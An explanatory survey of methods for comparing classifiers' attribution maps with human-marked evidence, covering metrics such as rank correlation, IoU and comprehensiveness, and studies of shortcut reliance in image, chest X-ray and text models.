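The rank correlation between a human map and a model's map is 1 if both put the cells in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Using ranks makes sense because a single setting can make a model's map sharper or more diffuse without changing the order of its cells.

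The human ceiling is the same correlation computed between people, and researchers often report a model's score as a fraction of it:

normalised score = ρ(model, people) / ρ(people, people).

The ceiling depends on how researchers compute it. Linsley and colleagues compared two randomly chosen ClickMe players on each picture and got a correlation of 0.58. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, repeatedly split the players into two halves and got 0.66, probably partly because averaging over several people reduces noise. A model whose correlation with people is 0.33 would score 57% against the lower ceiling and 50% against the higher one.

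A model can also score above the ceiling. Suppose that each player's map is one shared map plus independent noise. If two players' maps correlate at 0.58, each correlates with the shared map at √0.58, or about 0.76. A model that reproduced the shared map exactly would then correlate with single players' maps at about 0.76, which is 131% of the 0.58 ceiling.

Chance agreement can also be high. In ClickMe, two players' maps of two unrelated pictures correlated at 0.18. In the unblurring study, people's maps correlated with one another at 0.623 and with an artificial map of the picture's centre at 0.458. A model that always highlighted the centre could therefore score almost three quarters of the correlation between people. Das and colleagues checked for this by repeating their comparison without the human maps that correlated positively with the centre map.

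### Computing a model's attribution scores

Researchers have to estimate the model's evidence, for example with layer-wise relevance propagation, which revealed the model's reliance on the copyright tag in the horse pictures. Below, f(x) is the model's score for a label, given the input x.

**Gradients.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measure how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Close to a given picture, a network behaves roughly like a linear function, f(x) ≈ w · x + b, and the weights w are the gradient. A pixel's score is the size of its weight,

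|∂f / ∂x_i|,

taking the largest value among its three colour channels. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map.

A gradient can miss a feature that the network uses. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the entire output.

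**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by choosing a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα.

In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). *Explainable Deep Learning*, a survey from 2020, interprets each score as cumulative sensitivity along the line. The choice of baseline matters because a pixel identical to it always scores zero, so with a black baseline, a bird's black feathers would never count as evidence.

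**Grad-CAM.** This method uses a late layer of a convolutional network instead of the pixels. Such a layer has many channels, each a coarse grid that records where in the picture some pattern occurs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the label's score with respect to every value in each channel A_k.
2. Average the gradients over the grid, which gives one weight α_k per channel.
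3. Add up the weighted channels and set negative values to zero: map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k).

The map is usually less noisy than a pixel gradient, but it is coarse. A standard ResNet-50 gives a map of only 7 by 7 cells, which may be too few to separate a small marker from its surroundings. The third step also removes evidence against the label.

**Occlusion.** Here the researcher covers one part of the input at a time and records the loss:

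score_i = f(x) − f(x with part i covered).

Deleting each part of an input in turn and measuring how much the model's output changes doesn't require access to the network's internal values, but it does require a separate run for every part. The resulting scores can also be too low when evidence is duplicated. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful" and either is enough for a negative label, deleting one changes the output little, so both words score low.

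**LIME.** The method from the wolf-and-husky experiment hides several random parts at once in each of many copies of the input. The linear model that it fits to the resulting scores is

g(z) = w_0 + Σ w_i z_i,

where z_i is 1 if part i is present in a copy and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies, and the factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

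The weight w_i is the score of part i. In the review with "awful" and "dreadful", the model's score falls only when both words are missing. Covering one word at a time never removes both, but some of LIME's copies lack both words, so LIME can give each word a positive weight.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either containing an error. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values average each feature's effect over the possible orders of switching the features on, which gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

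Many language models compute attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a later step. DeYoung and colleagues warn that these weights do not in general show which words the model relied on, because by that step the model has usually mixed information from the whole text into each word's position. Some models instead have one part that selects words and a second part that predicts the label from those words alone, so DeYoung and colleagues treat the selected words as faithful by construction.

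Attribution methods are hard to check when nobody knows what the network used. For *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) generated puzzle pictures in which the relevant objects were known. They trained one model to use the objects' positions and another to take a shortcut. Widely used attribution methods did not distinguish between the two models.

### Measuring overlap

Let H be the words or pixels that people marked and M those with the model's highest scores. Intersection over union is

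IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|,

the size of the shared part divided by the size of everything that either side marked. Precision is the share of M that lies in H, and recall is the share of H that lies in M. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2|H ∩ M| / (|H| + |M|).

F1 and IoU always rank models in the same order on a single input, because F1 equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), but the rankings can differ when whole phrases are compared. DeYoung and colleagues count a phrase as correct if its IoU with a human phrase is above 0.5, since requiring an exact match would reject a phrase for one extra word. They then compute an F1 score from these matches.

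These measures require a decision about how many words belong to M. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids it by moving the cut-off through all the scores and summarising precision and recall at every point. The pointing game, which researchers use for images, looks only at the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if it lies inside the region that people marked:

pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses).

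A simple test checks whether the peak of a model's saliency map falls inside the region a person outlined. The test is easy to compute and works with rough outlines. But if the person outlined a bird, a map passes when its peak is on the bird, even if most of its total score is on the water around it. The share of the total score inside the outline would be low in that case, so measuring it would expose the problem.

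High scores are easier to reach by chance when the region is large. A random point lands in a region covering 40% of the picture 40% of the time, so a pointing accuracy of 50% is only slightly above chance for an object that size but well above chance for a small one. Low overlap does not always indicate a problem, since an object's surroundings can contribute to a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues note this when describing a picture of a butterfly in which the leaf also received high scores.

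### Removing the evidence

Overlap measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with people. Measuring what the model used requires an intervention. DeYoung and colleagues use two. Let p(x) be the model's probability for the label it originally predicted, r a set of words, and x∖r the text without them. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r).

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the words r are deleted. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. If r contains the words that an attribution method scored highest, the two measures test the method's faithfulness. A faithful choice of words should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also report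 results for randomly chosen words for comparison.

If r instead contains the words that people marked, the same formulas test the model without an attribution map. Carton and colleagues used them this way. The two losses have to be interpreted together.

| Loss when the human evidence goes | Loss when everything else goes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The model relies on the human evidence, which is enough by itself |
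| Small | Large | The model relies on something that people did not mark, possibly a shortcut |
| Small | Small | Either part is enough by itself |
| Large | Large | The model needs both parts, or the removal itself disrupts it |

Carton and colleagues give examples of the last two rows. In one Wikipedia comment, people had marked one insult and missed another. Deleting the marked insult lowered the model's probability by only 0.001, because the other insult was still there. In an e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man sitting on a couch and the hypothesis describes a man lying down. People marked only the two verbs, which show the contradiction. The model lost nearly all its confidence when the verbs were removed, and also when it received only the verbs.

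They also correct for the model's default answer. A model that predicts "no attack" for an empty comment will seem to find an empty set of words sufficient. Let p(∅) be its probability for the same label when the input is empty. The corrected comprehensiveness is

(p(x) − p(x∖r)) / (p(x) − p(∅)),

which gives the loss as a fraction of what the model loses when the whole text disappears.

The main weakness of deletion is the unnatural inputs it creates. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the network's training data. Zaidan and colleagues note that deleting a phrase from a text can similarly leave an ungrammatical sentence, and suggest replacing the words in the phrase with a neutral placeholder.

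For images, Singla and Feizi add random noise instead of blacking a region out:

x + σ · z · m.

Here z is the noise, σ sets its strength, and the mask m runs from 0 outside the region to 1 inside it. At σ = 0.25 people can still see what the picture shows, so a model that loses much of its accuracy is unusually sensitive to that region. On pictures of drakes, noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on any of the core regions lowered it by at most 4.6%. Regions of different sizes receive different total amounts of noise, so Singla and Feizi repeated the test with similar totals and found similar trends.

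### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier reads the ten-word review "Seen at the Rialto: a dull, clumsy and lifeless film" and gives a probability of 0.95 that it is negative. People mark "dull", "clumsy" and "lifeless". The model's three highest attribution scores are for "Rialto", "dull" and "film".

The two sets share one word out of three, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.33. Together they contain five different words, so the intersection over union is 1/5, or 0.2. This overlap is about what chance would give, since three words picked at random from the ten would share 0.9 words with the human set on average, for an F1 of 0.30. The low overlap makes "Rialto" worth testing, but a poor attribution map could also cause it.

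Deleting the three marked words lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, so the model hardly relies on them when the rest of the review is present. The model might still be able to use them, because "Rialto" might be enough by itself to keep the probability high, like the second insult in the Wikipedia comment.

Deleting only the unmarked word "Rialto" lowers the probability to 0.40, so the model now calls the review positive even though "dull", "clumsy" and "lifeless" are still there. This loss of 0.55 is eleven times the loss from deleting those three marked words together. If the model gives an empty review a probability of 0.35, the text without "Rialto" adds only 0.05 to that. The corrected losses are 0.05/0.60, or 8%, for the marked words and 0.55/0.60, or 92%, for "Rialto".

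The model therefore relies on the name of a cinema, the Rialto, in this review. To call that a shortcut, a person has to judge that the cinema has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film. The model may have learned to use the name because most of the training reviews that mention the Rialto came from one harsh critic. However, deleting the name also leaves a broken sentence, which may have contributed to the loss. Replacing it with the name of another cinema, in this review and in many others, would be a better test.

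## What have comparisons with human evidence shown for images?

In photographs, the regions networks rely on have generally been a poor match for the regions people rely on. In some tests, the match was no better than that of a map that highlights the middle of every picture. Low agreement alone has rarely been enough to identify a shortcut. The more informative studies also altered those regions and measured how the network's answers changed.

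### Agreement and the middle of the picture

Das and colleagues compared their human maps, which people made by sharpening blurred pictures, with maps of the attention weights in two networks that answered questions about the same pictures. The comparison covered 1,374 picture-question pairs and also included a model that predicts where people look when they haven't been asked a question.

| Source of the map | Rank correlation with human maps | The same, without human maps that favour the centre |
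|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention network (its best map) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Predictor of free viewing | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

The predictor of free viewing agreed with people almost twice as well as the better network, even though it was never given the question. This was largely because it favoured the centre of the image, and its maps correlated at 0.877 with an artificial map of the centre. On the human maps that did not favour the centre, the co-attention network agreed with people better than the predictor did. The network's maps therefore contained some information about where the answer lay, though not much.

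These results are weak evidence of shortcuts. Attention weights do not reliably show what determined an answer, and the human map is only one of many that would contain enough information to answer the question. Das and colleagues note that any region that includes the cat is enough to tell which animal is in the picture. People can often still answer without some of the pixels, so there is no single smallest region that a network ought to use.

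### Does agreement fall as accuracy rises?

Fel and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using 84 networks and the ClickMe maps of ImageNet pictures. They computed a gradient map for each network and divided its correlation with the average human map by the human ceiling of 0.66. The best network, DenseNet121, reached 38% of the ceiling. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy, reached only 22%. BagNet33, which classifies pictures from small patches and had 63% accuracy, also reached 22%.

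People mostly chose the faces of animals and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings. The centre of the picture mattered here too, since the average of all ClickMe maps, used unchanged for every picture, matched people's choices at least as well as half of the 84 networks did.

A gradient map may summarise some networks better than others, so agreement could fall even if newer networks used the same evidence as older ones. One of Fel and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem because it needs no map of the network. They took 200 pictures and revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that people had marked as important, against a background of noise. They gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture showed an animal, and tested the networks on the same pictures. They compared how quickly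 people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the picture became visible. More accurate networks again resembled people less, and BagNet33 resembled people most. However, the partly hidden pictures were unlike the networks' training data, which could affect some designs more than others.

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend and consider them equally likely. Recent networks may have become better than people at classifying ImageNet, or they may have become better at exploiting its shortcuts. Accuracy on ImageNet's own test images does not show which is right, because exploiting shortcuts would raise it too.

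It is unclear whether the trend continues in current models that combine pictures and text. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some described the whole scene, and others said what a person in it was paying attention to. The researchers trained four captioning networks on the same data, pairing each of two ways of processing the picture with each of two ways of producing the text. The experiment compared designs, so it does not test whether agreement falls as accuracy rises.

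The design of the caption-writing part mattered most. Networks with an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from word to word, reached 81% to 89% of the human ceiling. Those with a transformer, the design behind most current language models, reached 47% to 74%. But the LSTM networks spread their attention almost evenly, over the equivalent of about 195 of 196 patches, compared with 18 to 26 for people. Two simple maps each beat all four networks on one task. Average gaze on the other 199 pictures reached 94% of the ceiling when people described the scene, and an outline of everyone in the picture reached 98% on the other task. Correcting for people's tendency to look at the centre lowered the best network's score from 89% on both tasks to 68% on one and 54% on the other.

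Christian and colleagues also scored two much larger models. Molmo 7B-D reached 86% and 94% of the ceiling on the two tasks. The newer Qwen3.5 9B scored lower, at 76% and 66%, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The scores are somewhat inflated because each large model computes many sets of attention weights, and the researchers used the set that best matched human gaze. A high score therefore shows that attention in one part of the model resembles human gaze, but the model's answer may depend on other parts.

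The percentages from these three studies are not comparable, as the best networks trained or tested in each show.

| Study | Correlation with people | Human ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.62 | 42% |
| Fel and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.66 | 38% |
| Christian and colleagues, attention task | 0.24 | 0.27 | 89% |

The correlations are nearly the same. The last share is more than twice the others mainly because where two people look in a photograph matches much less than what they mark as important when asked.

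### Training networks on the maps

Linsley and colleagues had already used the ClickMe maps for training. When they taught a network with an attention mechanism to attend to the regions that players had chosen, its accuracy on ImageNet rose and its features became more like those people use. Fel and colleagues developed a version for any network whose gradients can be computed, which they call the neural harmonizer. For each training picture with a human map, it works as follows:

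1. Compute the network's gradient map.
2. Shrink both maps to a series of smaller sizes, so that coarse and fine agreement both count.
3. Rescale each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then set negative values to zero. This leaves only the regions that matter more than average.
4. Add the distance between the two maps to the usual classification loss.

If m_i and h_i are the network's and the human map at size i, and z⁺ stands for step 3, the total is

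classification loss + λ · Σ_i ‖z⁺(m_i) − z⁺(h_i)‖,

plus a standard penalty on large weights. The number λ sets how much agreement counts. Pictures without a human map contribute only their classification loss.

A vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others, gained the most. Its agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. Three convolutional networks also agreed better with people, and none lost accuracy.

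Some of this improvement follows directly from the training, which rewards the same gradient maps that the test scores. The animal experiment is better evidence of a real change. The harmonized networks were not trained to respond like people to partly hidden pictures, but they did so more closely than before, particularly the transformer. These tests show that using human maps need not reduce accuracy. But none of them broke a known spurious correlation, so they don't show that the trained networks stopped using any particular shortcut.

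### Features that people judged spurious

Fel's thesis reports that maps of where a network finds its evidence were enough for users to identify biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. Salient ImageNet gives people the easier task of judging whether each of a class's five most important features belongs to the object.

Singla and Feizi found at least one spurious feature in 93 of the 232 classes they examined. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), workers judged all five features spurious. Features ranked fourth or fifth were spurious more often than the top three, so looking at more than five features per class would probably have turned up more. Some spurious features were shared by several classes, such as tree branches for both the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a bird.

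Because these features came from one specially trained network and a different network might not use them, Singla and Feizi ran their noise test on a standard ResNet-50. Their clearest case was the drakes. The network classified 95.4% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but noise on the water reduced its accuracy far more than noise on the bird did. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. This is direct evidence that the network relies on the surroundings, but the test compares selected pairs of features and does not show that the surroundings matter more in those classes overall.

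*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the judgements to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 features (12.6%) spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious feature. The proportion was close to the 13.8% in the original 232 classes, which the researchers had chosen because networks' accuracy on them was especially high or low. The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a feature that responded to mountains was core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot".

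The larger study also corrected the noise test. Singla and Feizi had reported that four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions, and concluded that the networks did not distinguish between them. But they had measured the two losses on different sets of pictures, and the two kinds of region sometimes overlapped. Singla and colleagues instead used the same pictures for both measurements and treated everything outside a slightly enlarged core region as non-core. Let a_c be the accuracy with noise outside the core and a_s the accuracy with noise on the core. Their score is

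relative core sensitivity = (a_c − a_s) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where ā is the average of a_c and a_s. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. Without it, a network that tolerates noise well everywhere would seem indifferent to the core. For a ResNet-50 with a_c = 52.0% and a_s = 12.1%, the gap is 39.9 points out of a possible 64.1, which gives a score of 0.62.

Across 42 pretrained networks, the score averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Both averages are above zero, so by this measure networks depend more on the core than on the rest of the picture. Transformer-based CLIP models used without further training scored lowest. Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to the result. The accuracies of EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differed by 0.37 points on unaltered pictures but by 9.23 points when noise covered everything outside the core.

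Singla and colleagues then used the core regions in training, an approach they call core risk minimisation. One method adds random noise outside the core. Networks learned the noise when it was always present, so the researchers left it out of a random half of the training batches. The other method penalises the gradient of the loss outside the core, which discourages the network from responding to small changes there. They trained a ResNet-50 with each method alone and with both together.

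| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | With noise outside the core | With noise on the core | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

Together, the two methods raised accuracy by almost 12 points on images with noise outside the core, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so part of the gain may come from training on noisy surroundings. Photographs of the same objects in unusual places would be a stricter test. Ignoring the surroundings is also not always desirable. When the glare of a flame hides a matchstick, for example, the flame is good evidence that the matchstick is there.

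### Confident answers from unrecognisable pixels

A network's evidence can also be too sparse for people to interpret. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, gradually masked the pixels that mattered least to the predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. The networks still made confident predictions when only 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 in a picture of 32 by 32. People could not find any meaningful features in the remaining pixels.

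Carter and colleagues stress that patterns in the pixels left after masking can be valid within the dataset. Those pixels were enough for high accuracy on test pictures, so the networks were not just responding to random details of their training examples. The patterns are shortcuts if they fail on pictures from elsewhere, which the masking does not test. However, a trained network's output guided the choice of pixels, so their arrangement could itself reveal the label.

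### Radiologists' outlines and the lungs

Medical experts can outline the evidence for a diagnosis more precisely than players can mark what identifies a dog. In *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) asked radiologists to outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, creating the CheXlocalize dataset. They compared these outlines with maps from seven attribution methods, and used a second group of radiologists as the human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located the findings less well than the second group did, especially when the findings were small or had complicated shapes. Coarse maps would produce that pattern even if the network used the right part of the image. The result is therefore mainly a warning against using such maps to locate disease, and doesn't show how often the networks relied on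 shortcuts.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias*, trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on 10,000 chest X-rays. They deliberately made sex a shortcut by taking 4,500 of the 5,000 X-rays with an effusion from women and 4,500 of the 5,000 without one from men. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of sex and diagnosis, a vision transformer's accuracy differed by 37 percentage points between the best and worst combinations. The gap was 10 points for a network trained on balanced data.

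To find where the shortcut lay, they compared the biased network's attribution maps with those of the balanced network and of a third network trained to recognise sex. They divided each X-ray into a grid and ranked the cells by their scores. Let u, v and w be the ranks from the biased, sex and balanced networks. The shortcut score is

corr(u − û, v − v̂),

where û and v̂ are the values that a linear fit predicts from w. A high score means that the biased network's map resembles the sex network's map in ways that the balanced network's map does not explain. Swapping the roles of v and w gives a score for evidence related to the effusion. Each cell's contribution to a score can then be drawn as a map.

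The lungs filled 24.1% of the average X-ray. Of the 10% of cells that contributed most to the effusion score, 39.3% were in the lungs, compared with 10.0% for the shortcut score. When Achara and colleagues sorted the X-rays into eight groups with similar patterns, the shortcut score's share in the lungs was still lower in every group. The shortcut score's contributions were concentrated around the breast shadow and below the lungs.

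These locations are plausible for a shortcut based on sex, but a high contribution on the maps does not mean that the network used that cell. A cell can also contribute to the shortcut score because both networks rank it unexpectedly low. The lungs are only an approximate guide to the core evidence, since an effusion collects around them.

Masking gave more direct but mixed evidence. When the researchers used the group maps to cover the eighth of each picture with the highest shortcut contributions, the transformer's accuracy rose by 1.1 points and the gap between groups narrowed by 7.3. Covering an equal area of effusion-related cells lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and covering random cells lowered it by 6.5. But when the researchers chose the shortcut cells from each picture's own map, accuracy fell by 2.9 points and the gap widened by 3.2.

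The comparison was more consistently useful for finding mistakes. Achara and colleagues ranked the X-rays by how much the biased transformer's map agreed with the balanced network's, after allowing for the sex network's map. The fifth of X-rays with the lowest agreement contained 60.8% of the errors.

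## What have comparisons with human evidence shown for text?

Accurate text classifiers have often relied on words that people did not mark as evidence, but those words may be good evidence too. Researchers have therefore also asked people to edit texts. If someone changes a few words so that the correct label changes, a classifier that still predicts the old label must have missed those words or given too much weight to others.

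### Marked words in seven datasets

Several of the datasets in the ERASER benchmark had incomplete human evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues collected more. Freelancers marked evidence in the movie reviews, crowdworkers in BoolQ, and medical doctors in reports of clinical trials. The researchers also marked some examples from three other datasets themselves to measure agreement.

They then trained models that select words or sentences and predict the label from those alone. The table shows the model with the best predictions on each dataset. The task score is an F1 score averaged over the labels, except for CoS-E, where it is accuracy. The last two columns give the F1 score for overlap with the words people marked.

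| Dataset | Question | Task score | Model and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 0.71 | 0.47 | not measured |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia passage | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive? | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
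| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage right? | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense multiple choice | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction? | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Models that predicted well also agreed closely with the human marks on FEVER, but not on the movie reviews. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues trained the same design with and without the human marks. The task score hardly differed (0.92 against 0.90), but overlap with the marks fell from 0.69 to 0.38 when the model was trained without them. Different selections of words can therefore support almost equally accurate predictions. Low overlap alone doesn't show that a model relies on a shortcut. A movie review in the collection averages 774 words and may contain many reasons for its verdict, and a model that picks single words out of a marked phrase gets little credit for them.

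The benchmark also shows that an attribution method can match the human evidence without reflecting what the model used. On the clinical trial reports, attention weights ranked the human evidence highly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.51, compared with 0.01 for random scores. Yet deleting the words with the most attention changed the model's probability no more than deleting random words did. That model predicted poorly, but the pattern also appeared, in milder form, on the movie reviews, where the model's task score was 0.97. Attention matched the human evidence better than LIME did (0.42 against 0.28), but deleting LIME's top words lowered the probability more (0.19 against 0.13). Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that such explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's answers.

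### Predicting from the marked words alone

Carton and colleagues gave models only the words that people had marked as evidence. They used four of the ERASER datasets, the Wikipedia comments with personal attacks, and a set of short film-review snippets, for which they derived the marks from people's ratings of individual phrases. RoBERTa was the most accurate of their four kinds of model, but on five of the six datasets it lost more of its confidence than simpler models did when given only the marked words. Removing the marked words also had little effect on the simpler models, so their small losses do not show that they used the human evidence.

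A less confident model can still be right, so Carton and colleagues measured accuracy as well. Given only the marked words, RoBERTa did well on FEVER, MultiRC and the full movie reviews, and poorly on the snippets and the Wikipedia comments. On e-SNLI, its accuracy fell considerably if it had trained on whole texts, but much less if it had trained on marked words. The smaller drop may be partly due to a shortcut, because neutral examples have marks only in the hypothesis and a model could learn that an empty premise means "neutral".

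Some of the failures came from the annotators. One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotators marked the release date but not the album's title, and without the title the model lost almost all its confidence. Comments without an attack had nothing to mark. Failures can also come from the model, which may not have learned the rule that makes the marked words decisive. A model trained on whole texts may also handle fragments badly, so Carton and colleagues tried training on the fragments.

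They also deleted random shares of the marked words to see how the words worked together. In the movie reviews, snippets and Wikipedia comments, the remaining marked words usually still supported the prediction, so the evidence was largely redundant. In MultiRC and e-SNLI, the model's confidence fell quickly because the answer depended on combining several pieces of evidence. A low score on the marked words alone therefore means different things for different tasks. The scores were also unstable. On FEVER, for example, the sufficiency of the human evidence kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had levelled off.

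### Edits that reverse the label

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to rewrite movie reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The final dataset pairs 2,440 reviews with their revisions.

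Such edits show which words one person considered sufficient to reverse the label, but changing other words might also have reversed it. Two workers edited each review, and on average both changed only about a quarter of the places that either changed. The overlap fell from 42% for reviews of up to 50 words to 16% for the longest. An edit is therefore an even less complete record of the evidence than a set of marks.

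The table shows results for a support vector machine, a linear classifier that here used word frequencies, and for BERT.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear | 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Linear | 1,700 originals and their revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | 1,700 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
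| BERT | 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT | 1,700 originals and their revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear classifier did no better than guessing on the revised reviews. It had given high weights to words such as "romantic", which was more common in positive reviews, and "horror", which was more common in negative ones. Editors left these words alone. In the combined data, every negative review that contains "horror" therefore has a positive partner that also contains it, so

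P(positive | "horror") = 1/2,

and the word no longer predicts the label. BERT lost only about five points on the revisions, which Kaushik and colleagues suggest may be a benefit of its pretraining.

The linear classifier's 29-point drop is an inexact measure of its reliance on shortcuts, because the revisions have regularities of their own. A linear classifier trained only on revisions scored 91.2% on other revisions but 58.3% on originals. BERT also told originals from revisions 77.3% of the time.

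For natural language inference, workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI examples. The revised premises provide a sharp test for the shortcut of ignoring the premise. Each original pair has two such revisions, one for each of the other two labels, and the hypothesis stays the same. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis must give the same answer to both. If it was right on the original, it is wrong on both revisions. If it was wrong on the original, it is right on exactly one of them. With an accuracy of a on the originals, it should therefore score

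(1 − a) / 2

on the revisions. Kaushik and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier that scored 69.0% on the originals, for which the formula predicts 15.5%. It scored 15.4%.

BERT, trained on all of SNLI and given both sentences as input, scored 90.4% on the originals and 54.3% on the revised premises. If its predictions had not depended on the premise, it would have scored about 5% on the revised premises, so it clearly used the premise much of the time, but not reliably enough to respond correctly to small changes in it.

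### Contrast sets

Crowdworkers may not know what a dataset is meant to test, so in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers edit test examples from ten datasets. These researchers were usually the people who had built the dataset. One edit changed "once" to "before" in a sentence about an astronaut who "followed a normal progression once she was picked" for the job, which reversed the order of the two events. The editors did not consult a model while writing, so that the tests would not be tailored to one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

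A contrast set consists of the edited versions of one original example. Besides accuracy, Gardner and colleagues report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edit right. They tested people on four of the datasets to check that the edits had not simply made the examples harder.

| Dataset | Model, originals | Model, edits | People, originals | People, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
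| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (is a statement for or against a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what does a passage refer to?) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

Across all ten datasets, the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. Human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets in the table, so extra difficulty explains some of the models' drop on Quoref but little of it on the other three. The models were strong for their time, and most were built on language models from 2018 and 2019.

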